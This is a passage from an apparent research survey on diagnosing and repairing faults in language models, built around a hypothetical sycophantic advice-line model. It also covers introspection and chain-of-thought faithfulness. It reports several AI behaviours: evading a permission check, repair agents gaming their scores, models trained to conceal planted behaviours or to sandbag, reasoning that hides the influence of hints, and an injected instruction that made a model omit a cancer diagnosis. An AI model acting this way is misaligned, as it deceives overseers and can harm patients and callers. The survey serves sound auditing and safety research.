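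In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that generated random numbers. The code added its two inputs, named "max" and "min", in a way that allowed results above "max". Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

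Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether a language model could predict the effect of an edit. This predictor read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. With 30 responses per version, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of up to about 13 percentage points. The researchers therefore used only edits that had shifted the rate by at least 50 points, which they counted as substantial changes, or by at most 15 points, which they counted as no substantial change.

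Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also make up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations. Each score below is the chance that a predictor rated a randomly chosen edit that mattered higher than a randomly chosen edit that did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
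|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same overall result with a second target model and with different numbers of tool calls. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, again without success.

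The tools did affect the predictors' answers. In one conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. A predictor that read only the conversation noticed this. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, of which xqc is one, and they led the other predictor to conclude that changing the default would make no difference. In other cases the NLA corrected a predictor's mistake, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

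NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the descriptions that the predictor read stated the causal link only three times. Predictors tended to treat this omission as a sign that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not.

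These were mostly simple faults, and the predictors could only read activations, not change them. The researchers excluded steering because it is too close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to forecast. More complicated behaviour might leave clearer traces, but Karvonen and colleagues still conclude that causal claims drawn from these tools are only suggestive evidence, and they apply this to Anthropic's safety reports. When such a report says that a model viewed its evasion of a permission check as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have evaded the check had it viewed the evasion as illegitimate.

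The practical consequence is mild for a fault like the one on the advice line, because anyone who can send prompts to the model can delete the caller's opinion and see what changes. An investigation in this project cost only about $1–2 in charges for the investigating model. The consequence is more serious when nobody can delete the cause from a prompt. If the authority wants to know whether its model behaved well because it recognised a test, there may be no edit that removes the recognition without changing something else. A tool for reading activations would be most valuable in such cases, but its answer would be hard to check.

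### Finding a feature and changing it

Researchers who can change a model's activations can get stronger evidence. OpenAI did this in a study of emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect by training GPT-4o to write insecure code without disclosing it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

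In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after this kind of training. Several features that had become stronger seemed to represent morally bad characters, and the researchers named the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. Steering a model towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced them. The feature's strength also helped predict which models would misbehave. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to make it behave well again.

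This is closer to ordinary debugging than the language-switching case. The researchers knew which training data had caused the fault because they had supplied it, and they tested their explanation by intervening. Their comparison had a weakness, because the features that change most during training need not be the ones that produce a particular bad answer. In later work, OpenAI researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to a bad answer as opposed to an acceptable one from the same model, then used steering to test the features that contributed most. This procedure is more useful when someone has a bad answer but no earlier version of the model without the fault to compare.

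On the advice line, a developer could compare replies in which the model gave in to a mistaken caller with replies in which it didn't, and look for features that make giving in more likely. Steering against such a feature might make the model firmer, but it might also make it ruder or less willing to accept a correction from a caller who is right, because a feature that contributes to sycophancy may also contribute to ordinary politeness.

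### Repairing faults without locating them

A developer can also skip the diagnosis and train the fault away. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak in this way. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) followed in August with a larger test, in which AI agents tried to repair ten kinds of fault in small open models, including deception, hallucination, social bias and sycophancy, which was the advice line's fault.

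For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions, and another model read their code to enforce this.

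The score came from three to five sets of test questions per fault. For each set, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the repair had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model went from 0.6 to 0.8, the repair closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of the product of n fractions. Unlike an ordinary average, it is zero if the method fails to improve even one set. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

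The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a further set of questions the agents had never been told about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost all cases, they reduced the fault in conversations staged by Petri, the automated tester also used in AuditBench.

Repairs varied widely in how much of a fault they removed. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues ran two comparisons to see which parts of their system mattered. The complete system closed 23.3% of the gap in one and 29.4% in the other, so most of the measurable sycophancy remained.

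The comparison with people gives the agents an advantage. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or improve it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, but they see it as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

Agents that optimise a score may also find ways to raise it without repairing anything. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a test. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these cheating attempts, but they warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

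Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data, making more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Repairing one fault can worsen another, so the researchers rejected attempts that did this, as well as attempts that made the model refuse harmless requests or recognise tests more often. The alignment score came from the same Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to score well on, so it is weaker evidence than the results on unseen questions.

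None of this involved finding out where a fault was or why it arose. As with aspirin, that is no reason to reject a repair that works. But developers who skip the second and third steps of debugging must rely entirely on the fifth, retesting. They can retest only for faults already described and measured, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults first among the ways their approach could fail.

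### Whether a repair removed the cause

A repair removes only a symptom if it stops the fault in the situations people have looked at but leaves its cause intact. On the advice line, the cause could be any of several things. The caller's remark triggers the agreement in a particular call, but it matters only because of a tendency in the model's weights, which probably came from raters who preferred agreement. Deleting the remark, changing the weights and changing the ratings are different repairs, and each leaves any earlier causes in place. OpenAI undid a harmful change in the weights by returning to the previous version of GPT-4o, but the way it collected and used ratings needed a separate correction.

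A repair that works in situations unlike those used to make it has more likely reached the tendency itself. Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked against only one set of test questions, their repairs did not carry over to others. In another experiment, they accepted only methods that a model judged novel. The winning method for sycophancy did at least as well as the ordinary one on the scored questions but worse in Petri's conversations. A developer who looked only at the scored questions would have had no reason to prefer the ordinary method.

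Developers can also test a repair by training the model a little further on an unrelated subject. If the sycophancy returns, the repair probably only hid it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive further training.

The most direct evidence comes from removing the suspected cause and then putting it back. If sycophancy disappears when a developer trains a model without the suspect ratings and returns when training includes them, the ratings are a cause. These experiments are affordable on small models but very expensive on large ones, and a small model may not respond to the ratings as a large one does.

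Evidence from inside the model can help test a repair if the developer has not used that evidence to make the repair. Suppose a probe for the model's tendency to give in to callers responds as strongly after the repair as before, although the model's answers have improved. The tendency may still be there, suppressed by something the repair added. But if the probe stopped responding, that would not prove the tendency had gone, because the training might have changed how the model represents it.

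### Repairing the advice line

Suppose the authority suspects that its model agrees with callers too readily. To reproduce the fault, its staff write three versions of a question about savings. The caller gives no opinion in the first, a wrong one in the second, and the right one in the third. The staff run each version 30 times and count the correct answers. The figures here are invented.

| Version of the question | Before the repair | After a new instruction |
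|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Wrong opinion | 12 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Right opinion | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The first column of results reproduces the fault and identifies its trigger, since the versions differ only in the caller's opinion. The staff can narrow down the cause by attributing the same opinion to a neighbour, or by having the caller mention it after the question. If the caller's opinion changes the model's answer but the neighbour's doesn't, the model is deferring to the person it is talking to and not just repeating a claim it has read.

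The easiest repair is to add a line to the model's standing instructions telling it not to defer to callers about savings. In the invented results, this nearly eliminates the original fault, and a test with only mistaken callers would have made the repair look successful. But the model now contradicts nine out of 30 callers who are right. The new instruction biases its answers against callers' opinions, when those opinions should have no effect. A sound repair would make all three rates high and roughly equal.

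The staff would then try questions the instruction doesn't mention, such as whether a caller's partner counts as part of her household, or whether chest pain can wait until Monday. If the model's answers still follow callers' opinions, the instruction has corrected the cases it mentions but left the cause in place. The authority could also have a separate program remove those opinions before they reach the model. This would protect callers from the tendency without removing it. It is reasonable for questions about rules but could be dangerous for health advice, because a caller's belief that her pain is "only indigestion" may contain information the model needs.

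Changing the tendency itself is the developer's job. The developer might train the model on pairs of conversations in which the caller's opinion differs but the correct answer stays the same. It might also search its ratings for cases in which raters preferred agreement to accuracy, and train a version without those ratings. Either way, the authority would receive a model it had not tested. It would have to repeat the three-way comparison and every other test it relied on, and take the developer's word for what had caused the fault.

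## What models can accurately report about themselves

The authority could avoid much of this work if it could trust the model to report whether callers' opinions affect its answers. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing about motives and feelings, so it can give a plausible account of itself whether or not the account is true. Researchers who study introspection try to establish when such an account depends on the model's internal states, but they disagree about how close that dependence must be.

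### Light and strict definitions

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's report about itself as introspective. Three of them are that the report must be accurate, grounded and internal. A report is grounded if a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model is accurate, but its statement isn't grounded if it is only repeating its training. A report isn't internal if the model reached it by rereading its own strange answers and inferring that something is wrong.

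The last condition, metacognitive representation, requires a model to represent the fact that it is in a certain state, rather than just be in that state. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and then finish with "love" because of the push, even if nothing in the model had registered the push before the word came out. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

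Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare the model with an outsider instead. On their definition, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process of equal or lower computational cost that a third party could use. They illustrate the difference with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. If the model gives word i the score zᵢ, the probability of picking it at temperature T is

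pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If two candidate words score 2 and 0, the higher-scoring word has an 88% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and a 73% chance at a temperature of 2, so a higher temperature makes the text more erratic.

Suppose a model writes a disjointed story and then correctly reports that its temperature is high. The report depends on the temperature, because a lower setting would have produced a tamer story and a different report. It therefore meets a light definition of introspection, which requires only accuracy and a causal link. It fails the strict definition because another model could read the story and make the same guess with the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues found that models reasoning about their own temperature can appear to introspect in the light sense while failing in the strict one.

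The strict definition is more useful to the authority, because there is no reason to ask the advice model about itself if a second model could infer as much from the transcript.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Early experiments on whether models can accurately report about themselves gave conflicting results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that it had information the second model lacked.

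A 2025 study also led by Siyuan Song looked for the same advantage in judgements about language. The researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. Once the researchers allowed for how similar the models were, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

Binder's result may also involve less self-knowledge than it seems to. A model asked how it would answer a question can run the same computation it would use to answer it, and report the outcome. An outsider cannot do this, but the model can do it without representing anything about its own workings. Staff on the advice line could get the same information more directly by asking the model the question and reading its answer.

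### Planting a thought and asking about it

Lindsey's experiments get round the main obstacle to checking self-reports, which is that nobody knows what the right answer is. In concept injection, the researcher puts a known pattern into a model's activations and then asks the model about it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for many other words. The result is a vector v that stands for bread.
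2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so in some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. While the model reads the question and replies, steer it by adding v to its activations at one layer.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept.

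The order matters in the last step because a model that had already written "bread" could detect the odd word in its own text. Lindsey used 50 words and tried many layers and strengths.

| Models tested | Correct reports after an injection | False reports without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | about 20% at the best settings | 0 in 100 trials |
| Seven older released Claude models | lower | 0 in 100 trials |
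| Versions trained to avoid refusing requests | clearly above the false reports in some versions | often, in some versions |
| Base models, before training as assistants | no better than the false reports | fairly often |

Even the best models failed about four times in five. At low injection strengths, they usually denied that anything had happened. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model said it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean was calm. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. The successful replies also described how the thought felt, but Lindsey could not check these descriptions and suspects the models made them up.

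The models needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. People running an advice line could not describe a hidden fault to the model in advance.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had injected the vector for bread into its activations before the word appeared, the model often said it had meant the word and invented a reason for it. The model's report evidently drew on its earlier activations as well as the text, which is evidence of grounding. The experiment also shows that a model can easily give a sincere-sounding explanation for an answer that somebody else put there.

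### Whether the text gives the answer away

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that these and similar results do not establish introspection in a strong sense. Strong introspection, in their account, requires that a model's report depend on its internal states in a way the input alone cannot explain (privileged access), and that the model represent something about its own representations (second-order computation).

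In the first experiments, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. One set of labels measured how strongly a model's own knowledge showed up across its layers when a text contradicted that knowledge, for instance by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. Gemma 3 27B predicted these labels correctly 48% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the two names, "France" and "Rome", got 57% right. The classifier had no access to the model's processing, so the model could have made its correct predictions without such access either.

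In a similar task, Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels before computing the pattern that the model had to predict. The pattern still existed in the activations but no longer matched anything in the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

This objection does not apply to concept injection, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But a model that reports an injection might only be detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these prompts as injected thoughts, although they had roughly reproduced Lindsey's findings with few false reports in ordinary trials. When the researchers added the option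 of reporting a manipulated prompt, the models still could not tell prompt manipulation from concept injection.

Singh and colleagues point out that a one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large. The rule's output would often be correct and would depend on the internal state, but nobody would say the rule was examining itself. They do not claim that models are incapable of introspection, and they could not test the Claude models Lindsey had used.

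An authority could work without the second-order representation if it had a crude alarm that was reliable and specific. Confusing tampering with odd text is a more serious problem, because callers often say odd things.

### What the later experiments settle

An injection might simply make a model more inclined to say yes to any yes-or-no question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this bias in small open models. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injections raised the score for "yes" as much on factual questions whose answer was no as on the question about injected thoughts. Lindsey had found no such bias in a similar check on Opus 4.1, so the problem may be confined to smaller models.

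Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this problem by asking where the injection was. Their prompt contained ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of these words or at none, and the model had to give the word's label or answer "none". Guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over different labelling schemes, Gemma 3 12B found the right word in 66% of trials, Qwen3 4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 44%. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate. Llama also wrongly named a word in 37% of trials with no injection.

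Zou and colleagues then traced how the report came about by studying attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. When they replaced the outputs of 32 heads in the middle layers with those from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none". One or two heads in a later layer influenced which word it named. When the researchers made those heads attend to a different word, the model usually named that word instead.

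This is a good answer to the objection that models succeed by reading clues in the text. Zou and colleagues also respond to the objection that models are only detecting anomalies. They say that detecting an anomaly counts as introspective access if the model's report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the disturbance into words. That is reasonable under Lindsey's definition, but it does not show that a model can tell an injection from a strange prompt.

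*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with a probe trained on its activations at identifying which of nine sentences had been injected with a disturbance. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was still guessing. By the end of training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%, though the model's score fell to 37.7% when the disturbance was injected a few layers later. On a network with random weights, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. A disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model's ability to locate one is little evidence that it can access anything subtler. On the strict definition of introspection, the model's report might not count at all, because a probe that needs very little compute is more accurate,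 though only an outsider who can see the activations can use it.

Models that process pictures as well as text can also be tested on whether they distinguish a thought from something seen. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six such models, and only Gemma 3 27B reliably named injected concepts. It did so in 35% of trials with a blank grey picture, compared with 3% when the injection was the same but the question did not mention injected thoughts. It reported an injection in only three of 972 trials without one. But its success rate fell to 3% when the picture showed an unrelated object. With stronger injections, it often described the concept as part of the picture.

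The wording of the question mattered just as much. With one paraphrase, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures, although nobody had injected anything. For a picture of a dog, it reported the thought "loyalty".

These studies answer part of the critique by Singh and colleagues. Some models have access to artificial disturbances in their own activations that the text does not reveal. But these models confuse the sources of what they report, and small changes in the setting can remove this access. None of the experiments tested a state that arose naturally, as sycophancy does.

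### Accurate reports that bypass the state

A developer might hope to train a model to report such states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, using quantities they could measure exactly, such as the activation of a single neuron. They gave small models a text, asked for the neuron's activation at a particular word, and trained them on the right answers. The models' reports on new texts were highly accurate.

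The researchers then changed the neuron's value while the model was running. For neurons in later layers, the reports mostly failed to follow the change. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information that usually goes with it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. In Lindsey's terms, the reports were accurate but not grounded.

Their remedy was to make such replacements during training too, and to teach the model to report the replaced value. Leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, they minimised

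L = w·L(natural values) + (1 − w)·L(replaced values),

where each L on the right measures the error of the reports and w sets the balance between them. This removed most of the bypass and also made reports on unfamiliar kinds of text more accurate. The ability carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers that were missing from the training.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) applies a similar idea to larger models that divide their work among many sub-networks. The models learn to report which sub-network handled a given word. One model has 256 sub-networks in each layer, so guessing would rarely succeed, and an observer with full access can check every answer. Geiping found that models can learn this without losing other abilities, but nobody has an equally exact measurement of sycophancy to train on.

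A fault like the advice line's is a lasting tendency rather than a momentary state. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) studied something closer to this. The researchers trained models to make choices for 100 fictitious people with randomly generated preferences. One was Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine, with one weight for noise, another for price, and so on. The training never stated these weights. The researchers estimated them from the model's choices, asked the model to state them in a separate conversation, and measured the correlation between the estimated and stated weights.

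Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion weights already correlated well with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports of its preferences correlated poorly with its choices (0.25). Later, the first correlation had risen only slightly, to 0.92, while the second had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models in the same family never reported their preferences this accurately. Some learned to choose just as well, but their descriptions of their preferences tended to contradict their choices. A developer who saw only the good choices could not have told which models would describe them correctly.

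The researchers found that in models that reported accurately, the same parts of the network tended to matter for both choosing and reporting. A measure of this overlap averaged 0.34 in those models and 0.08 in models that reported inaccurately. If the result holds for other kinds of tendencies, developers could use this measure to decide whether to believe a model's report without knowing the right answer.

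### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues trained models to describe their own tendencies. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding spelling mistakes when asked to correct them. They then trained a single introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the copies. With the adapter attached, each copy learned to describe its own behaviour when asked. Further training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

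Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on the 56 AuditBench models. An auditing agent that could use it identified the fault in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The lead may be small, since Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for their best tool. The adapter named the planted behaviour at least once in 50 of the 56 models, even though the models had been trained not to confess.

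The adapter was less successful at revealing a common cause of a model's behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues attached it to a copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, up from two without it, but it never reported the hidden objective behind them.

The adapter also produces false reports. It reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses on two models from the sandbagging contest, and in 15.8% on comparable models that don't sandbag. A single such report is therefore only about twice as likely to come from a model that sandbags as from one that doesn't. Many responses together are more informative, provided the auditor already knows the rate for models that don't sandbag.

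The biggest obstacle for the advice line is that adapters work best on behaviour that a model acquires after the adapter is trained. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two faults after that training, the adapted models described them in 22% and 26% of responses. When the original model had the same faults before the training began, the rates were 8% and 10%. A developer who built an adapter for its finished assistant would be in the second situation, because the assistant would already be sycophantic.

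### States that a model does not put into words

Models may have internal states that they cannot report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the states that models can report, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how an activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts the model is ready to express, even if it does not express them in the current conversation.

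The researchers argue that these concepts form a privileged set that the model can report, reason with and use flexibly, while most of its processing stays automatic and inaccessible. They compare this to theories of the brain in which only a small part of brain activity is available for conscious report. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the set occupies a band of intermediate layers.

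If this picture is right, even a perfectly honest model could describe only part of what produces its answers. An advice model might be able to report that the caller thinks her savings are too high, but not that this automatically shifts its answer towards agreeing with her. Nobody has established whether models can report their own sycophancy.

A model can also be ready to express something without reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model with an injected pattern that the researchers associate with pain. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, a decoder could read it at the point where the answer forms, and the model could learn to name it without error. Yet when the researchers asked about it in various ways, the rate at which the model reported it almost never exceeded the rate in comparison runs, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

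In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), researchers inserted an instruction that made a model leave out clinical findings and reassure the reader. A second model then looked for signs of interference. It found them in two of 50 cases when it judged the answers, which were fluent and looked harmless, and in 49 of 50 when it judged descriptions of the first model's internal state. One answer replaced a diagnosis of kidney cancer with general reassurance, and a patient reading it could not have guessed that anything was missing.

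### How well people know themselves

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard of self-knowledge that people do not meet. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings, then said which was best and why. The pairs were identical, but shoppers most often picked the one on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered when the researchers suggested it.

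Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by inferring a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would. In the studies they reviewed, onlookers who knew only the circumstances tended to give the same explanations as the people who had made the choices. Such reports would not count as introspection under the strict definition that Song and colleagues propose.

Thinking harder may not make self-reports more accurate. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has argued that when people reflect on whether their beliefs are justified, they rely on processes no more trustworthy than the ones that produced the beliefs, and often just become more confident.

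Human advisers are also poor at reporting their own motives, so an employer who wanted to know whether an adviser deferred to callers would listen to her calls. But researchers can rerun a model from the same starting point with one thing changed, which they can't do with a person. This lets them measure how often a model's reports about itself are right, so there is less excuse for trusting those reports without checking them.

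### What the advice model's own account is worth

Suppose the authority thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is sycophantic, and asks the model whether it is. Suppose also that models report their own sycophancy as accurately as Opus 4.1 reports injected concepts. This second assumption is generous, because Lindsey chose the best settings and told the model what to look for.

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be sycophantic, and 20 of those would report it. If none of the other 900 falsely reported sycophancy, 980 models would deny it, including 80 that were sycophantic. A denial would therefore lower the chance that a model is sycophantic only from 10% to about 8%. A report of sycophancy would be conclusive, but a hundred trials without a false report cannot rule out a false-report rate of 3%. At that rate, 27 of the 900 would also report sycophancy, and a report would raise the chance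 to 20/47, or about 43%.

So the authority should investigate an admission and largely ignore a denial. Following up takes little effort because staff can use paired questions, but they should expect some false confessions, like those from the AuditBench models steered towards honesty.

A model's report about a particular answer could be more useful. The advice line's developer could follow Li's proposal and train the model to report when a caller's opinion has influenced its answer. Work by Tang and colleagues suggests how this might go wrong. In most of the training examples where the opinion changed the answer, the caller would have stated it forcefully. The model could therefore learn to report influence whenever a caller is forceful, whether or not the opinion affected its answer.

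Staff could test whether the model accurately reports the influence of a caller's opinion by comparing two kinds of calls. In the first, the caller states an opinion forcefully, but deleting it leaves the model's answer unchanged. In the second, the caller mentions an opinion in passing, and deleting it changes the answer. If the model reports an influence only in the first kind, its reports reflect the caller's tone, which staff can already hear, rather than the opinion's effect on the answer.

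## Whether a system can audit its own reasoning

Introspection gives a system information about its internal states, but an audit also requires a judgement about whether something has gone wrong. A model that accurately reported the influence of a caller's opinion on its answer would therefore not yet have audited itself. It might consider that influence appropriate, since callers know their own savings best. A model can also audit its answer without introspection, since comparing the answer with the published benefits rules may reveal a mistake.

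A self-audit is trustworthy only if it meets four conditions:

1. Access: the system has information about what actually produced its behaviour.
2. Honesty: it reports the faults it finds.
3. Skill: it can recognise a fault when it has the relevant information.
4. Independence: the fault does not also impair the check.

Outside auditors usually struggle most with access. A self-auditor ought to have better access, but it shares its weights with the system it is checking, so independence is harder to achieve.

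### Whether written reasoning gives access

The chain of thought is the most convenient record for a self-audit. The advice line's model could reread it and look for signs that the caller's opinion had affected the answer. This works only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning it describes what produced the answer.

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would acknowledge this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

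Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers on 498 questions. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong option, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The written hints led the models to switch answers 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates were almost unrelated to model size.

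These figures do not show that chains of thought became more faithful after 2025. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the first study and 74.8% in the second. Young suggests that more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

The definition matters a lot. Young scored every case by two methods. One searched for telltale words such as "professor" and, if it found none, passed the case to a panel of three models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

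| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

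The professor's opinion is the closest of these to a caller's opinion on the advice line, and its acknowledgement rate is either 54% or 97%, depending on the counting method. A model can write that a professor favours option C and then argue for C without referring to the professor's opinion. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet may not. An auditor should prefer the stricter count, because a model can mention an opinion without admitting that it changed the answer.

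Suppose callers' opinions change 30% of the advice line's answers, and the chain of thought shows this influence in 54% of those cases and never shows it falsely. Of 1,000 answers, opinions change 300, and the chain of thought shows no influence for 138 of them. It also shows none for the 700 unchanged answers. When an auditor finds no sign of influence, the chance that the caller's opinion changed the answer therefore falls only from 30% to about 16% (138 of 838).

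Someone who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough word count, the models mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the admission, but a simpler explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning.

Models may also leave out influences that seem harmless. Young describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A caller's opinion about her savings would probably look more like a helpful hint than a harmful one.

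Training can make the problem worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites experiments in which rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without affecting accuracy. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which means the model's written reasoning gives overseers less information about its behaviour.

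An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that overseers need only text that tends to differ when the model does something dangerous, not a complete account of the model's computation. Such text is more useful for detecting an explicit plan to cheat than for detecting a slight bias towards agreement.

### Why a reward for a clean report teaches concealment

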